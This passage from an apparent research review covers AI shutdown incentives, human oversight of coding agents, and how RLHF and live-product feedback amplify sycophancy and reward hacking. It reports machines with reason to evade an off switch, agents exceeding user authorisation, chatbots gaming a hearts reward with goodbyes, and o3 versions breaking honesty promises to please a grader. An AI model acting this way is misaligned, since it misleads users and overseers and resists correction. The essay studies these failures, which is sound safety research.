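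The game is worth playing again if the shutdown command works regardless of what the machine calculates. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, a policy worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can find a way around the switch has a reason to use it. A large reward for shutting down would make even machines without the fault shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent to shutdown, so any small gain from avoiding the switch would lead it to do so. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has some slight incentive to keep the module.

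### Accepting correction because of who gives it

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over this conditional obedience, which Milli and colleagues see as a feature and Carey sees as a bug. Those who call it a bug want a machine to accept a correction because of who gives it, not because the correction is probably right. This resembles Coyne's authority role for annotators. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) accordingly asks for an agent that shuts down whenever someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

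The best argument for this view is that a machine can't reliably detect errors in the same calculations it uses to decide whether to obey. In the example with 95% confidence and a person who errs 10% of the time, obeying lowers the expected value by 0.5 if the confidence is justified and raises it by 3 if the true chance is 60%. A designer should therefore require obedience if the chance that the machine is overconfident in this way is more than one in seven. The machine would reach the same conclusion only if it assigned the same probability to its own overconfidence.

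One objection to requiring machines to obey shutdown commands is that some commands are harmful, such as an order to stop a car dead on a motorway, and others come from thieves or children. A machine that obeys the right people still has to recognise them. Obedience is also hard to guarantee. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a related negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its setting, an agent earns nothing after shutdown, while a flawed reward gives some disasters a positive score, so the agent can favour a disaster over shutdown.

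The alternative also requires strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under several conditions, a machine that is uncertain about a person's goals will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed.

A machine can obey a stop command because of the operator's authority, without inferring that its action was bad. Developers can make the same distinction when they collect data, honouring every stop command while leaving open whether the work was bad.

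### What edits, retries and interruptions leave open

Most published figures on how people correct AI systems in live products come from coding agents, which read and edit files and run commands at a user's request. Each thing the user does has an obvious reading and several others:

| User's action | Obvious reading | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes the agent's work | It was wrong | The plan changed, or the work was only a temporary step |
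| Asks for another attempt | The first one failed | The user wants a second option to compare |
| Cancels an action | It was a mistake | It was too slow, or the user already had enough |
| Approves an action | It was right | The user clicked without reading, or couldn't judge it |
| Does nothing | It was fine | The user didn't look, or gave up |

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by apparent reason. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help; in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves; and in 5%, they had changed their requirements. A developer who treated every interruption as a sign of a mistake would often be wrong.

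Even the largest group mixes errors with facts the agent couldn't have known. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, has rules for separating the two. A message counts as a correction if it says the agent got something wrong or misunderstood, or questions one of its choices. Messages that add information the agent couldn't have had, or move on to the next step, are neutral. Whoever applies the rules must consider what the agent had just done and not judge by tone alone. However, the rules count any interruption of an unfinished turn as pushback, and Anthropic's list of reasons suggests this is too broad.

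Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. A language model did the labelling, and these early adopters may be unusually demanding.

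Whether users keep the agent's work is a more concrete signal. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit (a saved version of the project), and users deleted most of the rest. The share was 65% when the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 56% when the user wrote some of it too. But the commits written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written ones. Baumann and colleagues warn that users may have kept more of the agent's code in those commits because they checked it less, not because it was better, and the security results fit that explanation.

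### How little an approval says

Many agents ask permission before they run a command, which is close to the third option in the off-switch game. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Plans also give people more to disagree with.

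Anthropic tested how closely people pay attention to an AI agent's permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

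In the off-switch example with a 60% chance of a good action, a person who catches 13.6% of bad actions and never blocks a good one raises the value from 2 to about 2.5. A perfect judge would raise it to 6. Approvals from someone who catches so few bad actions are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approved command still has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and a rejected one has about a 4% chance. A rejection is therefore stronger evidence than an approval, though most rejected commands would be safe.

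The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. They also lacked a user's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what the user wants. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but a project's owner might have noticed that a harmless-looking command would delete something they needed. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that the classifier was better than users.

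Classifiers have trouble judging what a user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't cover a similar one later.

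Users often give blanket permission so that they won't be asked each time. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. One click can cover hundreds of later actions that the user never sees.

### Why silence is not approval

Users who give an agent blanket permission may still be paying attention. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks. Developers therefore can't infer from a rising interruption rate that the agent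 is getting worse, or from a low one that users are satisfied.

Silence is good evidence of approval only if the user was watching, could recognise a problem and would have bothered to object. A user who looks at one action in five and objects to 80% of the bad ones they see leaves 84% of bad actions without comment.

Some users stop responding because they have given up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A developer who treats the absence of further complaints as success could therefore count the users the agent served worst as satisfied. Explicit approval has a similar bias. Managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may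 be because managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

Developers could get better evidence by asking users who stop an agent to choose a reason, such as "wrong", "too slow" or "I changed my mind". If users agreed in advance, developers could also measure attention with occasional fake approval requests, as annotation programmes do with golden questions. They would then give little weight to approvals from anyone who had missed several fakes. Neither method would collect feedback from users who close the window without responding.

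## How training magnifies a small bias in the ratings

Unlike random mistakes, a bias that most raters share doesn't cancel out when a developer pools their ratings. Training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong tendency in the policy, because it shifts the policy towards whatever scores well.

Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. They study the clearest case, an answer that endorses a user's false belief. The user may state the belief or only imply it, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. A false answer to a neutral question doesn't count, because it shows only that the model lacks the correct information.

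### How a slight preference grows

Suppose users tell a chatbot that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Before training on the ratings, the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and corrects them 80%. Raters shown one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one about 62% of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer score 0.5 and every correcting answer 0.

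The best policy again weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so a correcting answer always has a weight of 1.

| Optimisation pressure β | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 93% |

At the highest pressure the model almost always agrees, although more than a third of the raters' choices went the other way.

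Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes how common the behaviour is by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

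where $\pi_\beta$ is the trained policy. The covariance on the right is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than answers that don't. The denominator is the average weight, which is always positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the covariance is 0.275 and the average weight is 1.34. Dividing one by the other gives 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

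The same formula applies to traits other than agreement, such as length or the confident tone that Hosking and colleagues found could hide errors from raters.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the covariance equals

$$p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Here $p$ is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average weight of the answers that show it, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is zero and training has no effect on agreement, however much raters would have liked it. At $\beta = 4$, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would rise to only about 7%, compared with 65% for the model that started at 20%.

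Developers can therefore limit the damage before RLHF begins by training the starting model on example answers that politely correct people. Shapira and colleagues note that if a model's knowledge of a subject stays firm whatever the user believes, training has almost no agreement to amplify. However, the theory treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing about films could spread to medical questions on which the starting model never deferred to the user.

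### When the effect changes direction

At low pressure, the change is approximately $\beta$ times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. In the example, this gives 28% agreement at $\beta = 1$, close to the true 29%. Agreement therefore rises at low pressure if agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers, and falls if they score lower.

Under strong training, the average score for a type of answer is a poor guide to how common it will become, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0, except for one in twenty that is warm and well written enough to score 2. Agreeing answers score much lower on average, and light training ($\beta = 1$) reduces agreement from 20% to 11%. But with stronger training, agreement rises to 21% at $\beta = 3$ and 41% at $\beta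 = 4$. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would think RLHF was fixing the sycophancy.

The reversal can also go the other way. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, agreement with the user rises under light training and falls under heavy training, because a few answers that correct the user score extremely well.

### Where the gap in scores comes from

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can directly show which kind raters favour. Shapira and colleagues summarise those comparisons with a single number for each prompt:

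$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is plenty of data, the average score gap equals $B$. A preference of 62% in every pair gives 0.5, as in the example.

Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is grovelling and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09, so their average score is lower than that of correcting answers. Agreement still rises once $\beta$ is above about 0.1, because training shifts weight from the grovelling answers to the other agreeing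 answers.

Raters' choices may also be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which $B$ is 0.32 in favour of agreement but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that this can't happen if the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a score gap in the same direction.

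The theory doesn't explain why raters would favour agreement. The main earlier evidence that they do is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such answers more supportive even when they don't share the belief, or they may share it and choose the answer they think is true.

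These explanations have different implications for who should rate the answers. If raters mainly favour their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from people who rate answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. They haven't tested this, but it matters for live products, where the person judging the answer is nearly always the user who asked the question.

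### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions about trivia and common misconceptions from a set compiled by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted doubt. In others, the user disputed the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

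On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed the first answer, and similar across question sets and reward models. On the other prompts, the correcting answers scored higher, so the theory predicts that training will make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

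The researchers then applied optimisation pressure by selecting the best of $N$ answers from an ordinary instruction-trained model. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Across all the prompts combined, the model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

Selecting the best of $N$ answers follows a similar formula to training, but only the ranking of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scored even 0.01 more than every correcting one, the method would pick an agreeing answer whenever there was one. For a model that agreed 20% of the time, the selected answer would agree 59% of the time with $N = 4$ and 97% with $N = 16$. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which makes the effect weaker.

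The researchers had measured the score gaps on answers from a different model, so the result isn't circular. But picking high-scoring answers will unsurprisingly favour whichever kind scores higher. The experiment also began with finished reward models and didn't examine the people whose choices had trained them, so the claim that the raters' bias passes into the reward depends on the theorems and on earlier work such as Sharma's. A model instructed to endorse a mistake may also write differently from one that does so unprompted.

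### Errors that the raters never made

In the Great Wall example, the reward model accurately learned what raters liked. A reward model can also get this wrong and give a high score to an answer that raters would have disliked if they had seen it.

Suppose one answer in a thousand contains an impressive invented statistic. Such an answer deserves the same score as the others, but the reward model overrates it by three points. Raters who judged a thousand pairs of answers would see about two such answers, far too few to correct the error reliably. These answers would make up 2% of the policy's output at $\beta = 1$, 29% at $\beta = 2$ and 89% at $\beta = 3$.

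Over-optimisation occurs when training a policy towards higher scores starts to make its answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known early account of it. The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

A more recent survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, traces such failures to three causes. First, a single score can't represent everything people want, so a sound proof and a made-up argument may receive the same score. Second, training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, such as length, deference or neat formatting. Third, when developers keep updating the reward model alongside the policy, the two can develop shared flaws that neither corrects.

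Wang and colleagues say that optimising such scores inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model gains a high score through features its designers didn't want. That seems too strong, because in the sycophancy experiment more optimisation made the answers more accurate on the prompts where the scores favoured correction.

Over-optimisation and the amplification of a rater bias need different remedies. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of answer, developers can have people rate examples of it and retrain the reward model on those ratings. They can also optimise less strongly against the reward model. If the raters themselves prefer agreement, collecting more ratings from the same people only measures that preference more precisely. Optimising less strongly would reduce the sycophancy, but it would also reduce the improvements that the ratings support.

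### Subtracting the bias from the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the raters. When a user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the Great Wall example, the penalty is exactly 0.5, the size of the gap. It keeps agreement at 20%, the starting model's rate, at any optimisation pressure.

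The penalty is deliberately small. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, it produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. If raters like clear explanations, the policy still learns to write clearly, because the penalty doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher when both correct the user.

The right penalty can depend on the optimisation pressure. In the example with a few very charming answers that agree with the user, it is zero at $\beta = 1$ and about 0.25 at $\beta = 4$, so a penalty that a developer worked out during light training would be too small under heavier training. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still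 rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The developer also needs to know when a user's belief is false, because penalising agreement with true beliefs would train the model to contradict people who are right. This is feasible for trivia but much harder for a dispute between colleagues when the model hears only one side.

Even with a list of false beliefs, developers need a way to detect when an answer agrees with one. The detector could be, for example, another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. An answer can endorse a belief implicitly, for instance by mentioning only the facts that support it, and training will favour any form of agreement that the detector misses.

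Suppose the detector catches 80% of agreeing answers in the Great Wall example and never flags a correcting one. With a penalty of 0.5 and $\beta = 4$, the results would be:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree | 20% | 36% |
| Answers that the detector flags | 16% | 13% |

The penalty still helps, since agreement would have reached 65% without it. But a developer who relied on the detector would conclude that sycophancy had fallen when it had nearly doubled. The detector would miss about two thirds of the remaining agreement.

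Nobody has yet tested the proposed correction from start to finish. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) showed that subtracting an agreement signal from each answer's score reduces sycophancy when a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that lowering agreement is fairly easy with a good detector. It is harder to find out whether a model trained with the smallest sufficient penalty keeps more of the benefits of RLHF than one trained with a cruder penalty, and they leave that to future work.

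### Models that learn what their grader wants

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, training only makes existing kinds of answer more or less common. A capable model might also learn a general strategy of working out what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves just like one trying to do what its developers intended.

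Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour followed:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, which describe a world where the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another.
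2. Generate a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the code they write.

The method requires a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties shared it, so a change in their code didn't show whom they were trying to please. The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three.

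They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. There was little or no such shift in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

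| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat had a similar effect. Its behaviour then shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before the training.

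The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, not a person, so the study doesn't show that RLHF teaches models to please human raters. The o3 versions were also not the finished product. Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency may vary with the setting, and that the documents could favour one party in ways they didn't notice. But there are signs of similar behaviour in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of attention to a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

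If models learn to please raters in this way, raters' weaknesses matter more than the covariance theorem suggests. A model that had learned that raters miss errors in confident answers could use a confident tone to get errors past them, even on a subject where no rater had ever rewarded it for doing so. Retraining might not help, because the model might learn only that raters had become stricter about a particular kind of question.

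Not every model trained by reinforcement learning shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that grader-pleasing depends on details of the model or its training.

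Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test competing arguments about them. One such argument, from *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, more likely. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

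Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks, divided evenly among ten kinds. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If there are a thousand kinds, it has only ten. A habit of considering what the grader wants can earn a reward on all 10,000 tasks in both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more situations.

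Developers often add variety to training to stop models from relying on narrow tricks, but this can favour pleasing the grader, which works on every kind of task. Variety alone needn't have this effect, because sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works on every kind of task. Pleasing the grader earns a higher reward only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, and biased ratings create such tasks.

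## Training on feedback from a live product

Some companies now train models on the reactions of people who use their products, usually alongside paid annotators' judgments. Users give a different kind of feedback:

| | Paid annotation programme | Live product |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Everyone who gets the item | The few who feel like it |
| What they judge | Usually two or more answers to one prompt | Usually one answer, with nothing to compare it with |
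| Who wrote the prompt | Often someone else | The person judging the answer |
| When they respond | When the task requires it | When they choose, often before acting on the answer |
| What the next batch contains | Whatever the developer selects | Whatever people say to the newest model |

### The case for asking users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use its product. An annotator who reads a reply to someone having a bad day can check its tone, but doesn't know whether that person wanted advice or sympathy. Users are also hard to simulate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train a coding agent for the code editor Cursor, find it much easier to simulate the computer that runs the agent's commands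 than the person who gives them.

Users can notice mistakes that an AI grader misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's written complaint. In real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge that hadn't seen the complaint preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

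These figures are rough because an AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on errors the researchers had planted. On those errors, machine-written complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

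Only about half of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were specific to the user. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training on that complaint would teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less success with this kind of feedback. Training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these conversations, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused.

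### Who chooses to react

Suppose users are satisfied with a share $q$ of answers. They react to a share $r_+$ of the answers that satisfy them and a share $r_-$ of the answers that don't. The share of reactions that are positive is then

$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

If 80% of answers satisfy users, and users react to 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, then 10,000 answers produce 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the reactions are positive. The developer would see the same counts if 44% of answers satisfied users and they reacted to 1.8% of all answers. The developer can't distinguish between these two products by collecting more reactions.

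Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. When they made dissatisfied users up to 30 times as likely to react as satisfied ones, the plain average of the reactions missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction estimates quality separately for each topic and weights the topics by how often users raise them. It missed by 4 to 13 points when they gave it rough advance estimates of how readily people react, and by 22 to 33 points without those estimates.

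They say that a company can get these estimates from its own feedback channel, but the channel records only how many people clicked. To work out how readily satisfied users click, the company would need to know how many users are satisfied, which is what it wants to find out. It could get better estimates by asking a random sample of users directly, provided that most of them reply.

Differences in how often satisfied readers react also affect training. Suppose an explanation of a tax form satisfies 90% of its readers, and one in 2,000 of those satisfied readers leaves a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies 60%, and one in 200 of those leaves a heart. The goodbye gets nearly seven times as many hearts per message, so a reward model that predicts hearts would score it higher.

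### Hearts as a reward

Meta's chatbot lets users press and hold a message to leave a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They raised the share of answers with hearts in this data to 10%, since a model could otherwise be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Any answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it.

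They then trained three versions of a chatbot, which differed only in how much the reward depended on predicted hearts. All three weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, both learned from annotators. Meta randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
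| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 more per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If the aggressive version scored 0.25 points lower on every prompt, the helpfulness reward model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than 16% suggests.

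The hearts reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the separate safety score to counteract them.

They also found reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The covariance theorem predicts that training will make a trait more common in this situation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

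Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the moderate version, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Someone reading individual conversations could easily miss the increase, because most goodbyes are harmless. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would earn nothing.

### What a heart doesn't measure

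Han and colleagues also used the reward model to predict how users would react to new chatbots. They scored ten earlier models' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested those models on users. This is good evidence that the reward model can predict hearts, at least for models not trained to get them.

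A reward model that gives extra points for "bye" predicts hearts more accurately, because hearts cluster on goodbyes. Accurate prediction therefore isn't evidence that people who leave more hearts are better off. The researchers also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, so they considered it useful only for tone and style. They call hearts a practical proxy and don't claim to have optimised true satisfaction.

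They chose hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. After adjusting for factors such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, users whose rate of leaving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that hearts cause people to return, since someone who already likes chatbots may do both. Even if they do, and the rate means hearts per message, the aggressive version's increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

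People also return to products that do them no good. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warm reply might comfort a lonely user or give them a reason not to call a friend, and the user could leave a heart in either case. To find out which happened, Meta would have to follow users for weeks, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, and ask about their lives.

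### Fifteen versions of a chat character

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project at Meta, whose apps let people create AI characters and chat with them. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven of them before the public launch. For each new version, they collected recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, trained reward models on those rankings, and used the reward models to train the new version.

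Week-long randomised tests on users measured the results in two ways. Engagement breadth was the average share of periods in which a person used the characters, and engagement depth was how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on their predecessors, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The team also trained models to predict what users would do, such as leave a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. They decided that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards because of four biases:

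| Bias | What users do | What a reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer | To favour long answers over questions |
| Ending bias | Leave a thumbs-up as they say goodbye | To favour flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | React more positively in some activities, such as romantic role-play, than in others | To recognise the activity instead of judging the reply |
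| Confounding context | React to how the whole conversation has gone | To score the mood of earlier messages |

The last two biases can make a reward model look better than it is. If it detects a happy conversation, it can predict a thumbs-up without using any information about the latest reply. This adds the same amount to the score of every possible reply, so it does no direct harm in training, but it doesn't help the model choose between replies either. The hearts reward model also took up to ten earlier turns as input, so some of its success at predicting hearts may have come from the earlier conversation rather than the latest reply.

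In the end, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies only to help choose which generated answers to train on. Rankings from trained annotators remained the main reward.

### Why version 12 failed

Before each release, Meta's team measured how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. For most successful versions, this win rate was between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations, apparently the best result so far, but only 43.7% on internal conversations, which came from staff and contractors. When Meta released it, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

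Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

One failure is weak evidence for a precise limit. The gap between the two win rates may be the more useful warning, because a figure below 50% means the reward model preferred the old version. The limit also applies only to each step. If every version beat the last 60% of the time under the same Bradley-Terry reward model, the eighth would beat the starting model 96% of the time. The team retrained its reward models along the way, so it did not rely on one set of scores for that many steps.

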